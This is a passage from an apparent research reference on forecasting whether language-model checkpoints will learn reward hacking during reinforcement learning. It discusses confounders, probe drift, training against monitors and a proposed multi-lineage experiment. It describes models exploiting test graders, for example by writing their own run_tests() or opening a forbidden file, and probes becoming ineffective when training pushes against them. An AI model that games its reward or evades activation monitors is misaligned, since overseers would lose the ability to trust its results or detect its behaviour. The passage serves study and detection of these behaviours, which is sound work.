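| Late | 15 | 80% | 0.5 | 7.5 |

A measurement that tracked only ability would rise from each checkpoint to the next. It would correctly rank the middle checkpoint as more likely to learn to hack than the early one, but wrongly rank the late checkpoint as more likely still.

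To test this explanation, a researcher can separately measure how often each checkpoint solves the training problems honestly and how often it completes the exploit when prompted to. The fairest comparison is between checkpoints that match on both measures. A linear adjustment for a single skill score would not remove a pattern in which hacking rises and then falls as skill increases.

Khalifa and colleagues tried to keep coding ability from affecting their hack rates on HumanEval by counting hacks only among solutions that passed the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every test would seem never to hack. This precaution is sensible, but the resulting share of hacks still depends on coding skill.

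### Exploration

GRPO can reinforce a hack only after the model has sampled one, so a checkpoint that gives more varied answers may find the exploit sooner without being more inclined to cheat. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) includes entropy, a common measure of this variety, among the checks for choosing a starting checkpoint. However, in Aphale and Liu's experiment, entropy may mostly have reflected how long each checkpoint had been fine-tuned.

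Fine-tuning can reduce exploration during later reinforcement learning. When Bansal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K improved. When they fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect the model was refining solutions it had already seen instead of looking for new ones. If the same is true of exploits, a fine-tuned checkpoint might hack less than its parent because it tries fewer approaches. Any measurement that fine-tuning happened to lower would then seem to predict hacking.

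Some checkpoints may hack more than others only because they discover the exploit during training. A researcher could test this by adding the same few exploit rollouts to the early batches of every run, so that no checkpoint has to discover the exploit. If the differences in hacking disappear, they came from discovery, but if they remain, the checkpoints differ in how readily they adopt an exploit they have already seen.

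A weaker test of whether exploration matters is to increase the number of rollouts per prompt. Bansal and colleagues did this with OLMo2-1B on mathematics, without reward hacking, comparing 5 rollouts with 64 on an easy set and a hard set of 10,000 problems each. With 64, the model learned more from each problem, but its final performance was about the same. However, the hard set included problems that the model solved in up to 8 of 64 attempts, and a hidden hack would be far rarer than that.

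### Hacks already visible in the samples

The reading may also reflect hacking that a sample of answers would have revealed. Deng and colleagues found that the base hack rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over, so another measurement could still add information. But if the researcher measures the base rate poorly, the reading will appear to add information that more sampling would have provided.

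Suppose one checkpoint hacks in 1 of every 1,000 answers and another in 1 of every 10,000. With 1,024 samples from each, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that neither sample contains a hack, in which case a researcher would record the checkpoints as equal. A measurement that ranked them correctly would then seem to have found a hidden disposition, even though 20,000 samples from each would have contained about 20 hacks from the first and 2 from the second. Researchers who claim that a measurement predicts hacking among checkpoints with "no visible hacking" should therefore report how high the hack rate could have been without a hack appearing in the sample.

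### Exploits in the training data

Pretraining text contains discussions of how to fool test suites and code that does it. A checkpoint trained on more of this text may represent exploits more distinctly and also write them more often. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes mid-training as the stage for "installing priors" and reinforcement learning as the stage for "scaling exploration". On that account, the data could cause both a high measurement before reinforcement learning and hacking later. The measurement could still be useful if exposure reliably led to hacking, but in Countdown-Code, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same contaminated examples as the Qwen models and hardly hacked.

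Researchers can change this exposure deliberately. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, including a mock article about how exploit-finding became a foundation of trustworthy AI. The study then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program early or hard-coding the expected outputs. It included four reinforcement learning runs per condition, and control models trained in a version of the environment without the loopholes.

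Training a model on 56,000 documents about reward hacking would probably raise a reward-hacking probe's reading, whatever attitude the documents took. To separate familiarity with hacking from a disposition to hack, a researcher could write a second set of documents that describes the same exploits but condemns them. If both sets raised the reading equally but only one led to more hacking, the probe would be responding to the topic rather than the disposition.

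Khalifa and colleagues suggest that pretraining specialised for code makes a model more likely to exploit a test harness. Their runs on off-the-shelf models, without fine-tuning, support this at 7 billion parameters, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't. At 3 billion, the general model learned to hack and the coding model didn't. Four models are too few to explain the reversal, but a measurement that reflected just the amount of code in pretraining would have predicted only the 7-billion pair correctly.

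### Checkpoints from the same family

Checkpoints from one pretraining run share an architecture, but several other factors change together during the run. Later checkpoints have seen more tokens and trained at a lower learning rate. In Bansal and colleagues' schedule, the learning rate is about 99% of its peak after 4 billion tokens, 42% after 30 billion, and 10% at the end. If the run includes mid-training, the data mixture changes too. If later checkpoints hack more, any of these changes could be the cause.

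Probe readings tend to rise as a training run progresses. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for twelve linguistic properties, such as part of speech, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Probe performance usually increased throughout training. Because a probe can score well by memorising words, they subtracted its score on a control task, where every word type has a random label, from its score on the real task. This corrects for memorisation but not for training progress. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) studied 360 checkpoints and found that probe accuracy on topics such as truthfulness and toxicity rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. Training progress might therefore be less of a problem when comparing later checkpoints.

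A different kind of reading might be easier to separate from progress. Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient of the language-modelling loss fell within the subspace that a probe uses:

$$\text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

Here $\pi$ is the subspace's share of the squared gradient, and $k/d$ is its share of the model's dimensions. If a subspace covers 1% of the dimensions but receives 4% of the squared gradient, its score is 2. Subtracting the control task's score gives a measure called Concept Energy. For several properties, Concept Energy peaked early in training and then declined, even though the probe's accuracy stayed high. Nobody has tested whether such a measure is related to reward hacking.

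Neighbouring checkpoints cause a further problem because they are nearly copies of each other. If the reading and the later hack rate each have a correlation of $\rho$ between one checkpoint and the next, $n$ checkpoints provide roughly as much information about the relation between the two as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

independent ones. With 40 checkpoints and $\rho = 0.9$, that is about four. Training all 40 would cost ten times as much as training four unrelated checkpoints and provide about the same evidence.

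Comparing models from different families avoids the problem of near-copies, but the models differ in other ways. Wu and Tang chose models from the last generation before reinforcement learning with automatic graders became a standard part of post-training, because earlier exposure to it might mask or interact with the hacking they wanted to study. Studies of newer models such as Qwen3 can't easily rule out these effects. A compromise is to compare models that share an architecture and pretraining. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does this with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and associates more hacking with post-training dominated by reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that the two models differ in their entire post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

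Branching gives a cleaner comparison. The researcher copies one checkpoint and continues pretraining each copy for the same number of tokens on the same learning-rate schedule, changing only the data. Replacing data is better than adding it, because adding data also changes the amount of pretraining, as it did when Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematical data to a 50-billion-token run.

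### Taking out training progress

When branching is too expensive, researchers usually adjust for progress statistically. Suppose that across a set of checkpoints, a reading $R$ and the later hack rate $H$ have a correlation of 0.8. Training progress $P$, measured in tokens, has a correlation of 0.9 with each of them. The partial correlation estimates the association that remains once a straight-line effect of progress has been removed from both:

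$$r_{RH\cdot P} = \frac{r_{RH} - r_{RP}\,r_{HP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RP}^2)(1-r_{HP}^2)}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.19}} \approx -0.05$$

If the reading and hacking were correlated only because each has a 0.9 correlation with progress, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The observed correlation of 0.8 is no higher, so the number of tokens alone would have predicted hacking just as well.

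The remaining association of −0.05 is too uncertain to show that the reading is worthless. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.41 with 20 independent checkpoints, and the usual formula gives no interval with only four. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the other correlations. If progress correlated with each quantity at 0.85 instead of 0.9, the remaining association would be 0.28.

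Controlling for training progress can also hide a real relationship, because training may itself create the disposition to hack. Suppose that latent propensity grows exactly in step with the number of tokens and fully determines hacking, apart from chance, and that the reading measures this propensity with some noise. If the reading and the hack rate each correlate with propensity at 0.9, they correlate with each other at 0.81, and controlling for the number of tokens reduces that correlation to zero. The reading would be a good measure of the disposition, but the result would be the same for a reading that tracked only the number of tokens. Separating the two cases requires checkpoints that have had the same amount of training but differ in how much they hack.

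### Controlling for too much

Adjusting for every available measurement to guard against confounding can hide a real effect if one of them is a step through which the disposition acts. For instance, a model inclined to cheat might produce occasional hacks before reinforcement learning, which GRPO then amplifies. Suppose the reading correlates with the base hack rate at 0.8, and the base hack rate correlates with later hacking at 0.8. If the disposition acts only through those early hacks, the reading correlates with later hacking at 0.64. Adjusting for the base hack rate reduces that correlation to zero, even though the disposition caused the hacking.

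Whether the adjustment is right depends on what the researcher wants to know. The zero is accurate for a developer who has already measured the base hack rate, since this reading adds nothing to what they know, but it is misleading for someone asking whether the reading detects a disposition. Adjusting for exploration raises the same issue, because a model inclined to look for loopholes may try more unusual answers for that reason.

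The order of events helps determine which variables to control for. The number of pretraining tokens and the data mixture come before the disposition, so the disposition can't affect hacking through them. But it may affect the base hack rate and success at prompted exploits. Reporting the association with and without adjustment for these two variables would show whether the disposition predicts hacking overall and whether it adds anything to what they already predict.

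### Whether the reading means the same thing everywhere

All of this assumes that a reading of 0.6 means the same thing at every checkpoint, which may not be true of readings taken from activations. PRIME, for example, built its directions at a late checkpoint and applied them to earlier ones.

Some fixed probes transfer well to later models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of each, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one instruction-tuned. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score depends only on activations along the probe's direction, so large shifts at right angles to it don't affect the score. The size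 of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. Directions for trivial properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts under distillation.

A stable AUC doesn't show that a probe can rank checkpoints, though, because AUC compares prompts within one model and a ranking compares scores between models. On a second test set, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, although the AUC changed by at most 0.042. Someone comparing average scores might conclude that distillation made the models more responsive to harm, even though the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before.

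Scores can also drift downwards. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning against a frozen probe lowered its average score on both harmful and harmless answers. Eventually the probe stopped flagging harmful answers, although the two kinds remained separable. Subtracting each checkpoint's average score on neutral prompts would correct for a shift that affects both sets of prompts equally. To correct for a change in scale, the researcher would also have to divide the difference by the spread of the scores.

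The alternative is to refit the probe at every checkpoint. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared the two approaches while a model's behaviour was changing. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown puzzles in which a file contained the target number and the prompt forbade the model to open it. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of rollouts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. (The target was also always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so a model that obeyed could still learn a shortcut.)

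In other runs, the researchers lowered the reward by a score based on the model's internal activations, and the model almost stopped opening the file. Every ten updates, they passed the same held-out rollouts from the original model through the current one and tested whether a probe could distinguish forbidden file accesses from permitted ones. The probe's balanced accuracy started at 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

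| How the score entered training | Original probe at update 150 | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients passed through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Gradients didn't pass through the score | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

When gradients pass through the score, training can reduce the penalty either by making the model open the file less often or by altering the activations so that the same behaviour gets a lower score. After this training, the original probe was almost useless, but a new probe could still find the information the original had used. The effect was milder for sycophancy, where the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 while a newly trained probe stayed perfect.

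These results suggest that a fixed probe is unreliable, but a refitted probe has other weaknesses. The refitted probe was nearly perfect even in models that had almost stopped opening the file, because it measured whether a model could distinguish forbidden access from permitted access. Its accuracy therefore couldn't have ranked the models by how likely they were to cheat. Refitting also gives each checkpoint its own direction and units, so scores can't be compared directly across checkpoints.

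Fel and colleagues trained against the readings, so their results may overstate how much a probe degrades in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that activations in reinforcement learning checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models. Early and late pretraining checkpoints could differ from each other much more than that.

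Another option in Fel and colleagues' study was to pass the model's text through a separate, frozen model and take the reading from that model. Every checkpoint is then measured in the same way. But the frozen model's only input is the text the checkpoint writes, so the reading would probably reveal little about a checkpoint whose answers contain no hacks.

Even a perfectly comparable reward-hacking probe could mistakenly respond to any prompt that mentions tests, much as Tsatsos's probe responded to prompts that only sounded harmful. His main test set partly guards against this by using alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". A similar set for hacking would pair legitimate requests to write `run_tests()` with tasks where writing it defeats the grader.

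Differences in models' knowledge of exploits are harder to rule out. Beigi and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model better at recognising and explaining exploits, while safety training can partly suppress their use. If so, mixing base and instruction-tuned models in a comparison could hide a measurement's predictive value, because the models that understand the exploit best have also had the most training against using it. Comparing checkpoints at the same stage of post-training would remove much of this effect.

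### When the ranking depends on the recipe

Even if a measurement passes all these checks, its ranking of checkpoints may hold only for the training recipe used to test it. In two comparisons from earlier in this reference, both involving Llama-3.2-3B, the order of two models reversed when the training changed.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| `run_tests()`, harder problems | Hacks on 78.9% of test problems | Phi-4-mini: 99.9% |
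| `run_tests()`, easier problems | Returns to hacking | Phi-4-mini: doesn't return to hacking |
| Countdown-Code, reinforcement learning alone | Doesn't learn to hack | Qwen2.5-3B: about 60% |
| Countdown-Code, after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples with 5% hacks | About 80% | Qwen2.5-3B: about 19% |

Phi-4-mini had less to gain from hacking on the easier problems because it could solve them, and fine-tuning exposed Llama to an exploit that it hadn't found by itself. A single measurement of each original model gives only one ranking of the two, so it can be right about only one row in each pair. A forecast could be right about both rows only if it combined the measurement with facts about the recipe, such as how often each model solves the problems without hacking.

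Averaging over recipes would hide such a reversal. If a reading correlates with hacking at 0.7 on hard problems and −0.7 on easy ones, the average correlation is zero, even though the reading is informative in both cases. A researcher who tests only on hard problems would find a strong positive correlation. A developer who relied on that result to choose a checkpoint for easier problems would tend to pick the one more likely to hack.

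## How to test a reading from model internals across many checkpoints

To test whether a reading predicts reward hacking, researchers would need to take it from many starting checkpoints, write down a forecast for each one, and then train all the checkpoints under the same exploitable reward. Repeated literature searches found no published study that does all of this, though several do part of it.

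*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) comes closest in design. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models, identical except for random seed, on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

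Yang and Park also used a linear probe to take a reading from each model before fine-tuning. The tenth of models with the highest readings included 7 of the 15 that later did best, compared with one or two expected by chance. The tenth with the lowest pretraining loss included only 2. So the probe identified some of the best models that pretraining loss, which is easier to measure, missed, although most of the models with the highest readings still did badly. The study used supervised fine-tuning and gave the models no loophole to exploit.

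In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted, before fine-tuning a model on a given dataset, whether the fine-tuning would make it more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. They tested their method on five held-out models and used only supervised fine-tuning.

| Study | Measured before training | Training that followed | Starting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Park | Activations, with a probe | Supervised fine-tuning | 278 |
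| Chen and colleagues | The dataset and the model's answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 17 |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy, pass@k for large k, and loss | GRPO without a loophole | Many fine-tuned versions of 3 base models |
| Deng and colleagues | Sampled answers | GRPO with a loophole | 2 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Readings come from during training | GRPO with loopholes | 7 |

### Choosing the checkpoints

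A small version of the experiment could use twelve checkpoints, three from each of four lineages. A lineage is one pretraining run and every model later trained from its weights. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini are good candidates because all three have learned to hack in versions of the `run_tests()` environment. OLMo could be the fourth. The experiment needs more than one lineage because model families differ in how readily their hacking generalizes to new problems, as EleutherAI saw with GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

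Within each lineage, the researchers would branch one base model by continuing its pretraining on three different mixtures of ordinary code and text, using the same number of tokens for each. They would not plant any hacks. If they make more branches than they can train, they can keep the ones with the most widely spaced readings. That makes an effect easier to detect but also produces a higher correlation than a developer would see among ordinary candidates.

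Next, the researchers would record measurements that take less compute, to check whether the reading predicts hacking better than they do. For each checkpoint, these are the base hack rate, how often the model solves the problems honestly, how often it completes the exploit when asked to, and its entropy. Catching a hack rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 answers per checkpoint, or about 60% of the rollouts in a 200-step run. Measuring entropy takes almost no compute.

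The choice of training problems can favour some checkpoints over others. Aphale and Liu sampled 16 answers to each candidate problem from a checkpoint in the middle of their series and kept the problems it solved between 1 and 14 times. This ensured the middle checkpoint could learn from every problem. A much weaker checkpoint might never solve many of the same problems, and models tend to hack more when they can't earn reward by solving the problem. Selecting the problems with a model from outside the comparison would be safer.

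### Fixing the reading and the forecast

Models from different lineages have activations of different sizes, so a direction from one can't be applied to another. The researchers would instead fix the procedure for finding it. They would use the same contrasting texts for every checkpoint, take activations at the same relative depth, and fit a new direction each time. To put the results on a common scale, they could define the reading for checkpoint $c$ as

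$$R_c = \frac{\bar{s}_c(\text{grader prompts}) - \bar{s}_c(\text{neutral prompts})}{\text{sd}_c(\text{neutral prompts})}$$

where $s_c$ is the length of the activations along the checkpoint's own direction. If the two averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the reading is 1. Repeating the measurement with reworded prompts would show how reliable it is.

The researchers would choose the layer and the prompts using a fifth lineage, then leave that lineage out of the test. Beigi and colleagues similarly used a separate set of problems to choose the layer for their interventions. They picked one that separated the grades well and gave results that were stable across neighbouring layers. A layer chosen this way is good at telling prompts apart within one model, but it may not be good at ranking checkpoints.

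Fixing these choices in advance matters because a meaningless reading can easily rank a small number of models correctly by chance. In Countdown-Code, two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack. There are 28 ways to pick two models out of eight, so a meaningless reading has a 1 in 28 chance of ranking both hackers above all the others. A researcher who tries ten unrelated readings has about a 30% chance that at least one will do this. Readings from neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the chance is lower when trying ten layers, but still well above 1 in 28. A more even split would also help. If six of twelve checkpoints hack, the chance of a perfect ranking by luck is 1 in 924.

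Cutoffs should also be set before the test. Aphale and Liu propose treating checkpoints with an entropy below 0.18 as risky, a value they calibrated on one of their Qwen seeds. Even on that seed, the cutoff flags the checkpoint with the second-best average peak over the three seeds and clears the one with the second-worst. It could do worse on checkpoints it wasn't fitted to.

The forecast should be simple. EleutherAI tried elaborate statistical methods for forecasting which exploits would emerge, but found that they added many adjustable choices without improving the predictions, so it used the slope of a straight line. In this experiment, the researchers would deposit the formula, the readings and the labelling rules with a third party before the first training step.

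### Training, control runs and labels

The researchers would then train every checkpoint with GRPO for 200 steps on the same hard problems with the `run_tests()` loophole, using five seeds. Because prompt order affects when hacking starts, they should prepare five orders and use each one once for every checkpoint. An order that delays hacking would then delay it for all the checkpoints. They should not stop a run early if its answers look suspicious.

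Each checkpoint would also have a control run in which the grader ignores any `run_tests()` the model writes. This run measures how quickly the checkpoint learns the intended task. If the reading predicts progress in the control runs as well as it predicts hacking, it probably measures how easily a model learns in general. The control runs also show how often a checkpoint writes its own tests when doing so doesn't affect its reward, which helps with labelling.

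A program can label most answers by running the real tests, but people still have to make some decisions, which may include whether a weak test function is harmless, whether to discard a crashed run, or which runs to extend beyond step 200. Someone who knows that a checkpoint had a high reading might be more likely to call its borderline answers hacks, so the people making these decisions should not see the readings or the checkpoint names.

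### Comparing forecasts with and without the reading

A developer already has the hack rate and the other measurements that take little compute, so a useful reading has to improve a forecast that includes them. This improvement is the reading's incremental prediction. Kang and colleagues compared predictors of task performance one at a time and found that, in one setting, accuracy before reinforcement learning accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Comparing predictors separately shows which is best alone, but using two good predictors together could add little if they measure the same thing.

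To allow for censored runs, researchers commonly model the hazard, which is the chance that hacking takes over at step $t$ if it has not done so already:

$$h_c(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta B_c + \gamma R_c + u_c)$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline shared by all checkpoints, $B_c$ is a score built from the easier measurements, and $R_c$ is the reading. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, raising the reading by one unit roughly doubles the hazard. The term $u_c$ covers anything else that makes the five runs from one checkpoint alike. Without it, the model would count them as five independent pieces of evidence about the reading. Twelve checkpoints are too few to estimate many coefficients, so $B_c$ should be a single score chosen in advance, such as the one Lyu and colleagues built from the hack rate, the grader's acceptance rate and the share of answers that earn reward.

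The researchers would fit this model to three lineages, forecast the fourth, and repeat until they had forecast every lineage. They would then do the same without $\gamma R_c$ and compare the forecast errors. Holding out single checkpoints would make the test too easy, because two close relatives of each held-out checkpoint would remain in the fitting data.

Researchers with several candidate readings must choose among them without looking at the held-out results. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) does this when predicting which problems a training run will improve on. It holds out each run in turn and picks the best measurement of the base model using only the other runs. The chosen measurement had a correlation with the improvements of 0.36 on one base model and 0.17 on the other. A single finished checkpoint from another family did better, at 0.52 and 0.34. The outcomes of earlier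 runs may therefore be a stronger baseline for a hacking forecast than any measurement of the base model, at least for predicting which prompts will produce hacks.

### Ranking checkpoints and getting the probabilities right

A forecast has good discrimination if it ranks the checkpoints correctly. For onset times, researchers can measure this as the share of pairs in which the checkpoint with the higher forecast risk starts hacking first. An uninformative forecast scores 50%. Censored runs, which end before crossing the hacking threshold, still count in many pairs. For example, if one run crosses the threshold at step 120 and another reaches step 200 without crossing, the first hacked sooner. Pairs in which neither run crosses provide no information.

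Four lineages of three checkpoints give 66 pairs, of which only 12 are within a lineage. A reading that puts the four lineages in the right order but does no better than chance inside each one would still get about 60 of the 66 pairs right, or 91%, even if it reflected only which developer made the model. The researchers should therefore report the 12 within-lineage pairs separately. To test that result, they can shuffle the readings among the three checkpoints of each lineage and see how often a random arrangement does as well. The 1,296 possible arrangements are enough for a meaningful test.

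Calibration is a different property. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, hacking takes over in about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if hacking takes over, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and both poor calibration and poor ranking raise the score.

A predictor can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities, as results from Chen and colleagues show. They combined four signals with a simple fitted formula and got an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. When they gave the same signals to the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206. Misbehaviour increased in only about 22% of the test cases, so giving every case a 22% chance would have scored about 0.17, which is better than the language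 model's score.

Forecasts from activations can get the direction of a change right but greatly underestimate its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that forecasts the effects of fine-tuning from a model's activations. For one hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Keyword and meaning-based checks of the data had predicted no change. The forecast could therefore help someone choose between datasets, but it was not a reliable estimate of how often the behaviour would occur.

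For hacking, a natural check is to compare each checkpoint's forecast chance of onset by step 200 with the share of its runs that start hacking by then. Because runs from the same checkpoint can differ by chance, even the best possible forecast can have a Brier score above zero. If 60% of a checkpoint's runs hack, the best forecast is 0.6, which scores 0.24 over many runs, so a score of 0.24 on that checkpoint doesn't indicate a bad forecast. Twelve checkpoints allow only a rough check of calibration, perhaps by comparing the four with the highest forecasts to the four with the lowest.

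### Why the checkpoint is the unit

Sixty runs of 200 steps would produce about three million rollouts but only twelve pairs of a reading and an outcome, because all five runs from a checkpoint share one reading. More seeds would improve the estimate of how each checkpoint tends to behave, and more rollouts would improve the estimate of the hack rate within each run, but only more checkpoints would add pairs.

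Treating runs as independent would make false discoveries common. With 60 independent data points, a correlation of about 0.25 is significant at the 5% level, but with 12 it must reach about 0.58. If the onset of reward hacking varies as much between seeds as between checkpoints, a reading with no predictive value would exceed the 0.25 threshold roughly 30% of the time.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, makes a similar point about seeds. It warns that researchers can work out how many seeds a comparison needs only from the spread between independent runs, not from fluctuations between the steps of one run or between prompts in one evaluation. The seed is the right unit for comparing two recipes on one checkpoint, as Deng and colleagues did, but not for testing a reading across checkpoints.

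The same caution applies to studies with large test sets. Chen and colleagues tested their forecasts on 426 combinations of model, dataset and type of misbehaviour, but with only five held-out models. Their results therefore provide a lot of evidence about datasets and types of misbehaviour, but much less about whether the method works on a new model.

### A hypothetical with twelve checkpoints

The following numbers are invented, apart from the costs. Suppose that a reading has a true correlation of 0.8 with a checkpoint's typical onset (ignoring the sign, since higher readings should go with earlier onsets). Suppose also that repeated runs from one checkpoint vary as much as the typical onsets of different checkpoints do, and that every run reaches onset. With $m$ seeds per checkpoint, the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

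$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2/m}}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between checkpoints and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation between seeds. With one seed, the square root is about 0.71, and the correlation shrinks from 0.8 to 0.57. With five seeds it shrinks only to 0.73.

The compute estimates below assume about 49 A100 GPU-hours per run, the average for Deng and colleagues' 4B runs. The last column gives the approximate chance of finding a significant correlation with an experiment of that size.

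| Checkpoints and seeds | Runs | GPU-hours | Expected correlation | Needed for 5% significance | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with 1 seed each | 12 | 590 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 12 with 5 seeds each | 60 | 2,900 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 80% |
| 20 with 3 seeds each | 60 | 2,900 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 94% |
| 24 with 1 seed each | 24 | 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 84% |

With one seed for each of twelve checkpoints, a strong relation would go undetected about half the time. Five seeds per checkpoint would take 2,900 GPU-hours, and spending those hours on more checkpoints with fewer seeds works better. Using 24 checkpoints with one seed each does slightly better than twelve with five, in less than half the GPU-hours. But a single seed can't show how much runs vary or distinguish a checkpoint that hacks in every run from one that hacks in half of them. The table also assumes that the checkpoints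 are independent, which branches of the same base model are not. Five lineages with four branches each and three seeds per branch would be a reasonable compromise.

The assumption about seeds is plausible because real runs vary widely. Deng and colleagues found an average gap of 27% between halves of their repeated runs. If onsets roughly follow a bell curve, this means that single runs have a standard deviation of around 40% of the typical onset. Nobody has measured how much onset varies between comparable checkpoints, so a pilot should do this first. Deng and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-0.6B took about 13 GPU-hours each, so 60 pilot runs would take about 800 GPU-hours.

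Testing whether the reading improves on a baseline's predictions requires a larger experiment than testing whether it correlates with onset. Suppose the baseline score $B_c$ correlates at 0.6 with both the reading and the observed onset. With twelve checkpoints and five seeds, the expected correlation between the reading and observed onset falls from 0.73 to 0.58 after adjusting for the baseline, just below the 0.60 required for statistical significance. With twenty checkpoints and three seeds, the adjusted correlation is about 0.52, above the required 0.46.

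Nor would five seeds be enough to show that two particular checkpoints differ. The standard formula for the number of runs per group, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, is approximately

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

According to *What Broke & Why*, if the standard deviation between seeds is five percentage points, confirming a gain of five points takes 16 runs per configuration, and confirming a gain of two points takes about 99. The proposed experiment avoids needing so many runs per configuration by looking for a trend across all the checkpoints.

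One control run for each of twelve checkpoints would add about 590 GPU-hours, bringing the five-seed version to around 3,500. That total is well under half of what Deng and colleagues used for their dataset, but it excludes the compute needed to sample answers and make the branches.

### What the possible results would show

A positive result would be most convincing if the reading improved the forecast for held-out lineages, ranked the checkpoints within each lineage, and didn't predict progress in the control runs. That would show that, for this loophole and this kind of training, the activations contain information about later hacking that the simpler measurements don't. If the reading ranks checkpoints well but no better than the baseline score does, a developer can count hacks instead.

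A null result would be harder to interpret. If twelve checkpoints show a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.57. That would be good evidence against the strong relation in the hypothetical, but it would not rule out a moderate one. A null result would also be weak evidence if nearly all checkpoints began hacking at about the same step, or if the reading changed whenever someone reworded the prompts. A null result counts against the reading itself if the reading is reliable, onsets vary widely, and the baseline score does predict them.

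Mixed results are quite likely, and some would be informative. A reading that ranks lineages correctly but not the checkpoints within them probably reflects something about how each developer trains its models. It might still help someone choose between models from different companies, but four lineages are too few to be sure. A reading could also predict whether hacking takes over but not when. This might happen if the reading reflects what a model can do with an exploit, while chance determines when the model finds one. If a reading ranks a new lineage's checkpoints well but its predicted probabilities are all too low, researchers could correct them using a few training runs from that lineage.

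A reading might also predict reward hacking only on hard problems, where honest solutions earn little reward. To find out, the researchers could repeat the experiment on easier problems with a few checkpoints from each lineage, using the same readings, and analyse the two recipes separately.

### Changing the direction before training

Even a strong correlation within lineages wouldn't show that the measured direction makes a model more likely to learn to hack. The branches differ in their data, and a mixture that raised the reading might also have taught the model to write better test code. To separate these possibilities, researchers could copy one checkpoint several times and change the activations along the measured direction in some of the copies before training.

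Beigi and colleagues strengthened a direction $v$ at a chosen layer by adding a fixed amount of it to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

They made such changes while the model was answering questions, which tests whether the direction affects hacking in a model that has already learned it. To test whether the direction affects learning, researchers would make the change in the starting checkpoint before training, for example by adding the vector to the layer's constant term. A positive $\alpha$ raises the reading and a negative one lowers it. They would also add a random direction of the same length to other copies of the checkpoint, because any disturbance might affect training.

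Researchers would repeat all the baseline measurements before training the copies. If the change has already made the model hack more often, GRPO may just reinforce the extra hacks. The direction would still have caused the later hacking, but through behaviour that ordinary sampling could have detected. A change would be more interesting if it left the hack rate, ability and entropy unchanged and still made hacking take over sooner.

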